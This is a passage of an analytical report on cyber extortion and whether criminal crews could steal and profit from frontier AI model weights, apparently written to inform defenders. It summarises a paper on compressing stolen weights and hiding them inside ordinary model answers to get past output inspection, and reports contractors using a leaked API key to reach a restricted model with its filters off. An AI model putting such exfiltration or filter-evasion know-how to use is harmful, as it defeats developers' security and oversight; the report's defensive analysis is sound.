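A typical payment is also much smaller than the average. Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, reports an average of $1.88 million for the second quarter of 2026 but a median of $150,000. The average had nearly tripled in a single quarter, while the median had halved. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to a few large payments for stolen data, particularly from law firms. A group called Silent Ransom had phoned the firms' staff while posing as IT support, and in some cases its members walked into the offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer.

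### Who pays, and for what

Estimates of the share of victims who pay range from 15% to 48%, depending on which victims the source counts. The lowest figures come from Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), which draws on the company's own cases, and the highest from a survey by the security company Sophos, *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026).

| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid |
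|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims that criminals claimed | 28% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | All its cases | 19% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Cases of data theft alone | 15% |
| Sophos, early 2026 | Surveyed organisations whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% |

Coveware says its cases are not a representative sample. Its clients have hired a firm that generally advises against paying, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, which is most useful to companies that refuse to pay. Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. A survey can capture payments that victims never reported to the police, but the answers depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit.

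Chainalysis's figure has a different problem, because it depends on criminals' claims about whom they attacked. Some groups list old victims again or copy names from other groups' leak sites, which makes the share of victims who paid look smaller. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis put the share at 63.8% in 2024, whereas Coveware's quarterly rates that year ran from 25% to 36%. Both companies have recorded a fall since then, so the decline is better established than the exact percentages.

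Sophos found no such decline among organisations whose data attackers had encrypted. About half of them have paid in each of the past four years. All three sources could be right if these victims pay as often as before while a growing share of attacks involves only data theft, for which most victims won't pay. Coveware's cases fit this explanation. Encryption or other disruption appeared in 42% of them in the second quarter of 2026, down from 58% in the first.

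The clearest evidence about data theft comes from Cl0p, because it used nearly the same method for years. Each time, it found a zero-day flaw in a popular business product, copied data from as many of the product's customers as possible and then demanded payment. SecurityWeek, citing Coveware, reports that more than 25% of victims probably paid in the first campaign, in 2021. About 20% paid after the attack on users of GoAnywhere, a file-transfer program, and less than 2.5% after a similar attack on users of MOVEit. Almost nobody paid in the two most recent campaigns.

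Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) explains that extortion without encryption was still fairly new when Cl0p began. Companies have since gained experience. Some have had the same customer data stolen more than once in a year through different suppliers, and paying one thief doesn't protect the data from the next.

Encrypting victims' data still earns attackers steady money. The ransomware service Akira attacks many mid-sized companies and generally demands smaller ransoms, which its victims pay more often than average, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). Data theft can also pay very well, but mainly when the victim's business depends on secrecy, as a law firm's does. Threatening to leak a list of sales contacts puts much less pressure on a victim.

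### Why a promise to delete data is worth little

A company that pays attackers to delete stolen files gets only a message that the files are gone. Even a video of someone deleting them would prove only that one copy was deleted.

When police seized LockBit's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. Many lawyers and response firms had thought victims could rely on LockBit's promises, because a group that published data after taking a payment would scare off future payers. But that reasoning applies only to publishing the data, since future victims would not notice if a crew kept a copy.

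Other criminals may also get hold of the data. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus used OAuth tokens to steal sales records, including price quotes, belonging to customers of Klue, a market-intelligence service. On 24 June Klue told its customers that Icarus had said it was taking steps to delete the data. Klue had reportedly paid, although this is unconfirmed. Another group then posted what appeared to be the same data and demanded a ransom. It had apparently obtained the files by breaking into Icarus, much as ShinyHunters had broken into TeamPCP. Even if Icarus intended to delete the data, it may therefore have been unable to delete every copy.

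When an affiliate and a ransomware developer work together, each may have a copy of the stolen data. AT&T reportedly paid a ransom in 2024, but a few months later a different hacker posted what he said were its call records.

In a Veeam survey, 69% of organisations that had paid a ransom said they had been attacked more than once. The other attacks may have come before the payment, or involved different criminals and different data, and the figure means little without the rate among organisations that refused to pay.

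Coveware concluded in 2025 that paying to suppress stolen data had "de minimis to zero utility", according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*. It softened this slightly in its 2026 report, conceding that a payment may reduce the risk of publication in the short or medium term. A delay of a few months could help a chip designer about to launch a product, but it has almost no value when the stolen files are passwords and keys, because the company has to replace those whether it pays or not.

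### Money, status, amusement and ideology

Attackers' stated motives are poor evidence of their real ones, since a thief may claim a cause to win sympathy or claim to want only money to seem professional. The gains they sacrifice are better evidence. Lapsus$ lost the chance to steal the rest of Microsoft's code by announcing the theft too early, and Uber's intruder gave up valuable access by posting on Slack. Attackers who wanted only money would have kept quiet, as the thieves at Fireworks did.

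Amusement is harder to separate from status as a motive, because a prank also impresses other hackers. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes attackers who redirected a company's website visitors to a pornographic site for a couple of hours, which could not have earned them much. Ideology is harder still to establish, even in the attack on Brazil's health ministry.

Attackers published security researchers' personal details and made false emergency calls that sent armed police to the researchers' homes. The Board thought the attackers wanted to retaliate, stop investigations or silence the researchers. Any of these could also protect a profitable crew.

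An attacker who wants attention can get it from a famous victim even if the victim refuses to pay. In August 2026, a thief using the name CyberLeek found a way to make money from that attention. CyberLeek began publishing stolen footage of *Grand Theft Auto VI* a week before Rockstar Games planned to reveal much of the game. *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that CyberLeek launched a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends mostly on popularity, and put a link for buying it on the footage. CyberLeek also offered to sell advertising space on future leaks.

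CyberLeek also published a manifesto presenting the leaks as a protest against Rockstar's decision not to sell the game on disc. The grievance may have been real, since many players shared it, but CyberLeek didn't need to sell a token to protest. Researchers Kapko interviewed thought money and attention were the more likely motives.

This scheme could make money without a ransom. Each new clip advertised the token, and Rockstar's refusal to pay would only have given CyberLeek a reason to publish more. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, instead tried to identify the leaker by asking federal courts to make Discord, Google, Microsoft and X identify the accounts involved. Judges had approved three of the four requests by 24 August. CyberLeek's websites were offline by then, possibly because the subpoenas had frightened the people running the sites.

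It was unclear whether CyberLeek had broken into Rockstar or got the footage from an employee. Few thefts from AI or chip companies would attract enough viewers for such a scheme, since hardly anyone would watch daily leaks of circuit diagrams. Public interest in the game was much greater, and analysts expected it to bring in at least $3.3 billion by the end of its launch week.

### Which defences held

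Lapsus$ and similar groups failed against some of their targets. The Board found that the most resilient organisations used MFA through an app or a physical token and quickly detected suspicious account activity. Companies that followed an established response plan suffered less damage, and the most effective ones had a separate way to communicate during an attack. These findings rest largely on the companies' own accounts, and a company with one good defence often has others, so it is hard to measure how much each defence contributed.

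| Defence | Where it would probably have helped | Where it would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| MFA through an app | Snowflake, where stolen passwords worked alone | Twilio, Uber and Cisco, where employees could relay a code or approve a prompt |
| FIDO2 hardware key | Twilio, Uber, Cisco and Snowflake | MGM's help desk, Okta's contractor, the Salesforce calls, Drift and the corrupted packages |
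| Rapid detection | Microsoft, Okta and Cisco, where it cut the attack short | Drift's customers, whose own networks the thieves never entered |
| Rehearsed response | MGM and M&S, by shortening the disruption | Any case in which the data had already gone |
| Separate communication channel | Uber, where the intruder was in the company's Slack | Any case, as a way to keep the intruder out |

The Board's praise for app-based MFA is best read as a comparison with texted codes, since attackers got past app prompts at Uber and Cisco. The Board found hardware-backed FIDO2 logins the most resilient, as the failed attack on Cloudflare suggests. Expensive security software on employees' computers did little to stop attackers who had tricked someone into giving them a login.

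Detection works only if the intruder can't switch it off. Attackers deleted one organisation's detection system from its cloud, and the organisation later installed a second as a backup. Even fast detection may be too late to prevent a theft, since malware can copy a key in seconds. But a company that notices an hour later can still cancel the key before someone uses it, so detection works best with a practised response.

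Some organisations didn't know which systems they could safely turn off when they were attacked, so they had to list their systems and work out how they fitted together while the intruder was still inside. A company can do this work in advance. During an attack it may have to act within minutes, as the Co-op did when it shut down parts of its network. A response plan should also cover warning customers. Okta suspended the compromised account within an hour of escalating the alert but took two months to notify the customers who might have been affected.

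Lapsus$ joined its victims' crisis calls and listened to their plans. Companies that had set up a separate channel could plan without being overheard. A second chat program isn't enough if employees open it through the same single sign-on, because an intruder with a stolen login can open it too.

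## Whether criminals could steal frontier model weights and profit from them

No extortion crew has publicly shown that it holds the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Stealing the weights and making money from them are separate problems. A crew that wanted to sell the weights would need both access to them and a buyer, and it might have only one.

### RAND's levels of attacker

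RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five matching security levels. A developer at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers at level 3 and below. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of a developer's know-how.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
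|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers; skilled groups making untargeted attacks |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates; insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups |
| 5 | 1,000 leading experts | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

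RAND assumes that a crime syndicate already has plenty of equipment for attacks but no access to the target. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware affiliate as a syndicate of about ten people with about $1 million, nearly the same figures that RAND uses.

Real crews match these figures only in part. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, but several were teenagers. ShinyHunters extorted over $70 million in about nine months, enough to pay for dozens of million-dollar operations. Crews also seldom spend months on one company. RAND puts even a skilled group at level 2 when its attacks are untargeted, as TeamPCP's mostly were. The same crew could therefore be a level 2 threat to a developer most of the time and a level 3 threat if it decided to concentrate on that developer.

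RAND places insiders and crime syndicates together at level 3 because stopping them takes a similar investment. It treats them as different attackers, since syndicates have skill but no access, while insiders have access but few resources. A crew that bribes an employee has both skill and access, and Lapsus$ openly advertised for insiders.

At SL3, the weights stay on dedicated, centrally managed machines. Employees work with the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive access requires approval from more than one person. The developer monitors that access, sets up decoys, hires elite outside testers and keeps two independent layers of security.

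These measures would defeat much of what worked at Uber, MGM and Twilio. A caller who persuades the help desk to reset an engineer's login gains that engineer's access, but at SL3 no single engineer should be able to copy the weights. The crew would have to take over several people's accounts or break the software that protects the weights, while someone is watching for such attempts.

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, not on measured break-ins, and its feasibility scores describe a single operation. If 50 independent attempts each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one phone call will often stop the next. Even so, a defence that will probably stop any single attempt is not enough for a developer that several crews attack every month.

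### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

Anthropic has been the most explicit about criminals. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. These cover weight theft by non-state attackers, according to ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI policies. Anthropic first activated them for Claude Opus 4, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

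A crew could exploit a gap in the protections. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, having previously excluded only those working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). An engineer with deep knowledge of the systems who took a bribe might therefore fall outside what Anthropic says it can stop.

In 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of security controls it planned. Anyone who needed the weights would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. The company also planned to set up fake weights that would trigger an alarm if an intruder opened them.

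Until February 2026, Anthropic was also committed to reaching SL4, the level for stopping most state-backed groups, once its models became capable enough. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company then turned this commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry, while leaving its existing protections in place. The change makes little difference to a crew working alone, but it matters if the crew sells its access to a state.

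OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's April 2025 version required stronger security for highly capable models and listed measures such as layered defences and restricted access. It did not tie these measures to a RAND security level, so outsiders cannot easily tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

Google uses RAND's scale. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google recommended roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks. It reserved SL3 and SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls the wording "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" vague, and notes that RAND never puts a number on "likely" in its own definition.

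By RAND's definitions, SL2 would not reliably stop a crime syndicate, and it does not cover insiders. Google's framework promises SL2, so it does not commit the company to keeping out ShinyHunters. Google may well protect its weights better than the framework requires, since it has spent years defending itself against states.

Experts on AI security worry more about states than about criminals. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other countries came first. Threatening foreign governments would not deter criminals such as teenagers on Telegram.

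### How long copying the weights would take

If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in 8 bits, the file is 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Copying it over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. At 1 gigabit a second, it takes a little over two hours.

Crews regularly claim to have stolen a terabyte or more. Lapsus$ claimed more than a terabyte from Nvidia, Money Message 1.5 terabytes from MSI, the new Lapsus$ about 4 from Mercor, and Nitrogen 8 from Foxconn. The victims confirmed none of these totals, but Australian police seized about 100 terabytes from one address in the TeamPCP case, so storing a terabyte is not an obstacle. Time is not an obstacle either, since the median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for 14 days.

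The size of the weights file protects it only if the developer limits how fast data can leave. A developer can do this more easily than most companies, because a server that runs a chatbot mainly sends out text. A page of 500 words takes about 3 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte model is as large as some 330 million pages. Anthropic introduced early limits of this kind when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The limits have to apply to each server or account, because a cap on the developer's total traffic would have to be too high to stop a theft. If 100 million people each received ten pages a day, the developer would send out 3 terabytes daily, three times the size of the model.

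A thief can also shrink the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, while a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later. They divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. They stored corrections for the remaining error, then expanded the model again and trained it further to recover lost performance.

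The paper tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The original model scored 56.5%. A copy compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 scored 54.9% after repair, while a copy compressed to the same size with a leading conventional method scored 23.5%, no better than guessing. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The repair consisted of further training on a billion tokens (word fragments) of text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights given the same training also scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's ability must have come from the stolen copy.

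The results for larger models are less impressive. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, and at 3 bits the new method did no better than the conventional one. The researchers gave this 7-billion-parameter model only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the loss. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink to a tenth of a bit per parameter, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the model could still answer questions.

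Exam scores may also not reveal all the damage. The 1.5-billion-parameter copy predicted ordinary web text noticeably worse than the original, even though its MMLU score was nearly the same. Small errors build up over long programming or hacking tasks, so a buyer who wanted a frontier model for that work might be disappointed.

Still, even the tested level of compression would help a thief. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take up about 144 gigabytes, less than the 190 gigabytes Lapsus$ published from Samsung. It would cross the 100-megabit connection in just over three hours. Repairing the compressed model with further training might not cost much. Training usually takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a billion tokens would need roughly 4,000 hours on a modern AI chip, or about $12,500 at $3 an hour. But the thief would need a couple of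 hundred chips linked together, and a model this large might need far more than a billion tokens.

### Hiding the theft in ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues also considered a developer that inspects everything its servers send. The thief then has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers to fake or hijacked users. The time this takes, in days, is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives in a day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

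The paper's example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, with 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each answer available for hiding data. Putting its figures into the formula gives these times:

| What an average user receives | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
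| Text, images, voice and video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters even more than compression, so a developer could gain a lot by keeping the machines that hold the weights separate from those that send out pictures and sound, as the paper recommends.

Two of the assumptions favour the thief. Compressing to 1/32 leaves half a bit per parameter, which is harsher than the level at which the small model kept most of its ability. The paper also assumes the developer has only a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any day, so a six-month theft would succeed 83% of the time. If the developer noticed as quickly as the median victim in Mandiant's cases, which took 14 days, the six-month theft would succeed about once in 11,000 attempts. The four-day theft would still succeed about five times in six.

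The paper assumes that the thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights unencrypted. SL3 is designed to prevent that step, and nobody has publicly shown a crew doing it at a frontier developer. Few crews could also run 200,000 believable accounts. The calculation fits a patient state better than an extortion crew, which would probably copy the file as fast as the connection allowed and hope to finish before anyone noticed.

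### The models that have already leaked

The International AI Safety Report, a review by an expert panel, says there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Three earlier leaks could count as exceptions.

NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image generation, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that there has been no known theft of model weights. In October 2022 someone broke into its code repositories, and its image models appeared online as a free download. NovelAI confirmed the break-in. Hobbyists were soon running the models at home and blending them into free models of their own. The claim therefore holds only for leading general-purpose models, which NovelAI's image generator was not. It was an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

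The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company announced the model. Meta had been giving the weights to approved researchers, and somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The leak didn't require a break-in, because many people outside Meta already had the weights.

In January 2024 an unknown user published a model called Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies where a copy came from. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Llama and Miqu.

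No one is known to have demanded a ransom or sold the weights in any of these cases, and the people responsible gave the models away. Two of the three leaks came from copies that the developer had deliberately shared, a risk developers can avoid by keeping their weights to themselves. But cloud providers and business customers increasingly want to run models on their own machines, and each such arrangement creates another place where the weights can leak.

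The leaks also did little lasting damage to their victims. NovelAI stayed in business and released better models. Meta openly released Llama 2 four months after the first Llama leaked, and Mistral was soon selling newer models than Miqu. A leak of today's most capable models could be worse for everyone else, because malicious users could do far more harm with them than with a 2023 chatbot.

### Ways to make money from the weights

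| Route | Who pays | Thief's running cost | What could identify the thief | How long the value lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom | The developer | Almost none | Negotiation and payment | Until a newer model replaces it |
| Sale of the file | A state or a rival developer | None after the sale | The buyer, or a watermark | Months |
| Paid access to a copy | Many small customers | About $17,000 a month | The hosting company or a customer | Months, or until the host shuts it down |
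| Sale of the way in | A more capable attacker | None | The buyer or the forum | Until the developer finds the intruder |
| Free leak | Nobody | Almost none | Boasting, or a watermark | The fame comes at once |

A developer has an unusual reason to pay a ransom, because model weights lose much of their value within a year. If a payment delayed publication by six months, the developer might be selling a better model by then. But paying would mean trusting criminals with a file that the developer may have told governments is dangerous. The developer would also struggle to keep the payment secret, since it would need the authorities' help to find the copies.

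The ransom would have to be enormous to justify the effort. Suppose an operation costs $1 million, RAND's figure, and has an illustrative 5% chance of success. If 15% of developers then paid, the rate Coveware saw when attackers only stole data, the crew would need about $133 million from each payer to break even. The largest ransom publicly reported by 2024 was about $75 million. A frontier developer could afford more than that, but the crew would be relying on one victim to pay a record sum.

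To sell the weights, a thief must find a buyer who can use them. Running a stolen model is cheap. Eight AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each can hold the one-terabyte example, and renting them at $3 an hour each costs about $17,000 a month. The buyer also needs to know the model's architecture (the design of the network that the weights fit into), but RAND thinks a thief might work that out from the weights. Serving millions of people, or training a better model from the stolen one, takes far more chips, which only large companies and states have.

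A legitimate rival that bought stolen weights would risk its whole business for a short-lived advantage. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a model that took $80 million of computing to train could be matched for about $10 million two years later. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a buyer could wait for a similar model and get it legally.

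Watermarks wouldn't prevent the sale, but the rival would have to worry about them too, because it could never be sure of having found them all. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that hides in the weights a record of when and where a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to add, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after training the model further. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

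States have fewer legal worries as buyers and more use for the weights. Some criminals have already tried to sell to them. US prosecutors said that Cameron Wagenius, the soldier who extorted AT&T, had offered stolen data to what he believed was a foreign military intelligence service. But a state able to use a frontier model can probably also attack the developer directly, and would then get later models without anyone knowing. Buying from a crew would also risk exposing the state's intelligence service, because such a conspicuous theft would draw attention to the crew.

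Criminals could rent out access to a stolen copy, and customers for this already exist, since LLMjackers sell access to commercial models. One of them charged $30 a month, and at that price about 576 subscribers would cover the cost of renting the chips. But a reseller with stolen keys pays nothing for computing and can always offer the developer's newest model, while a stolen copy falls behind as the developer's models improve. A stolen copy would be worth more only to customers who want a model without safeguards. The crew would also have to rent powerful machines for months from a company that may ask questions or receive a warrant.

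A crew might profit more from using a stolen model than from selling it. Anthropic's public Fable 5 and its restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too, and nobody would be monitoring their requests. The crew could use the model to break into companies and collect ransoms, without having to advertise it or find a buyer. An open-weight model would provide much of the same benefit without the theft.

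### Selling the way in to someone stronger

A crew that breaks into a frontier developer's network could make money without reaching the weights by selling its access, as access brokers routinely do. The buyer might be a state-backed group with the people and patience to go after the weights. The crew would get paid early and avoid the most difficult and dangerous part of the theft.

Anthropic's current commitment covers attackers other than states, and SL3 is likely to hold against a syndicate. But a defence built to stop only criminals is weaker if they can pass on their access. A syndicate that breaches the first layer of security and is stopped at the second could hand its access to a level 4 attacker, who would not need to breach the first layer.

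TeamPCP's malware may have stolen the token that North Korea used against Axios, in which case the crew has already helped a state. A broker on a forum rarely knows who the buyer is, so a crew could sell access to an AI developer to an intelligence service while believing the buyer was a ransomware affiliate.

A broker who did not recognise the company might charge only a few thousand dollars for a login worth millions. The developer can block this route by resetting the login before the buyer uses it, so fast detection matters even when the first intruder seems harmless.

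### Whether criminals would try

There is a good case that someone will steal a frontier model's weights. The most ambitious crews now have millions of dollars and have used at least one zero-day exploit. Criminals have already broken into Fireworks and reached parts of some customers' models, and the ENCFORGE ransomware looks for weights by file type. AI agents also make it cheaper to keep trying. For members of the Com, few thefts would bring as much status as stealing a famous model.

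The best reply is that these criminals attacked exposed targets. Fireworks runs other people's open models, and ENCFORGE's known attack very probably hit a decoy. Neither case required the attacker to beat a frontier developer's defences. A rich group also won't necessarily be patient. ShinyHunters earned its $70 million by finding one weakness and using it on dozens of victims, and it would have given up that income by spending months on a single target.

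AI companies also have plenty to steal that is easier to get than model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the model without copying it, storing it or paying for chips. Source code, training methods and customer records are also easier to reach than weights. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could obtain a developer's know-how through exposed passwords, deceived employees or corrupted software.

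Police attention is another deterrent. When the ransomware group DarkSide stopped the flow of fuel through the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the White House got involved, the group announced within about a week that it was closing, and the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin paid in ransom. Stealing a frontier model would probably draw in intelligence agencies as well as police. A crew that wants a steady income therefore has good reason to steal customer data rather than model weights.

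This argument is persuasive for criminals who weigh risk against profit, but not all of them do. ShinyHunters broke into the FBI, a target any cautious criminal would avoid. Lapsus$ announced its break-in at Microsoft before it had finished downloading the code, and Arion Kurtaj attacked Rockstar from a hotel room while on bail. Police attention can be part of the appeal for such people, and they could leak the weights for free without needing a buyer, chips or a negotiation. A free leak would also do the most damage, because every state, rival and criminal could download the file on the same day.

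A crew is therefore unlikely to plan a theft of frontier weights for money, at least while stolen keys and customer data bring in money faster. An attention-seeking group stealing them by luck is easier to imagine, as is a broker selling access without understanding its value. Both become more likely if developers let copies of the weights spread to places with weaker security than their own.

### Finding weights by accident

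Crews mostly collect access in bulk, so one could find weights without looking for them. RAND lists stealing extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way thieves get around a company's main defences. A developer may guard the machines that serve its model but forget a checkpoint on a researcher's server, a copy at a cloud provider or an old backup.

In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had mistakenly exposed 38 terabytes of private data through a link they had published for downloading open-source models. The data included passwords, keys, internal messages and backups of two employees' computers. It isn't known to have included a frontier model, but it was many times the size of one.

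A crew that found model weights might not recognise them, since someone searching for passwords could easily skip a huge file of numbers. Ransomware might encrypt the file along with everything else. If the crew did recognise the weights, it would probably follow its usual routine of demanding a ransom, setting a short deadline and then publishing, without considering that publication could not be undone.

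Developers can make intruders less likely to find model weights by keeping few copies and recording where each one is, which RAND already expects at SL2. Anthropic's planned decoys could help too, since a crew that searches everything it reaches is likely to open a file labelled as the company's newest model. Opening the decoy would set off an alarm, alerting the developer to the intrusion before the crew found a real copy.
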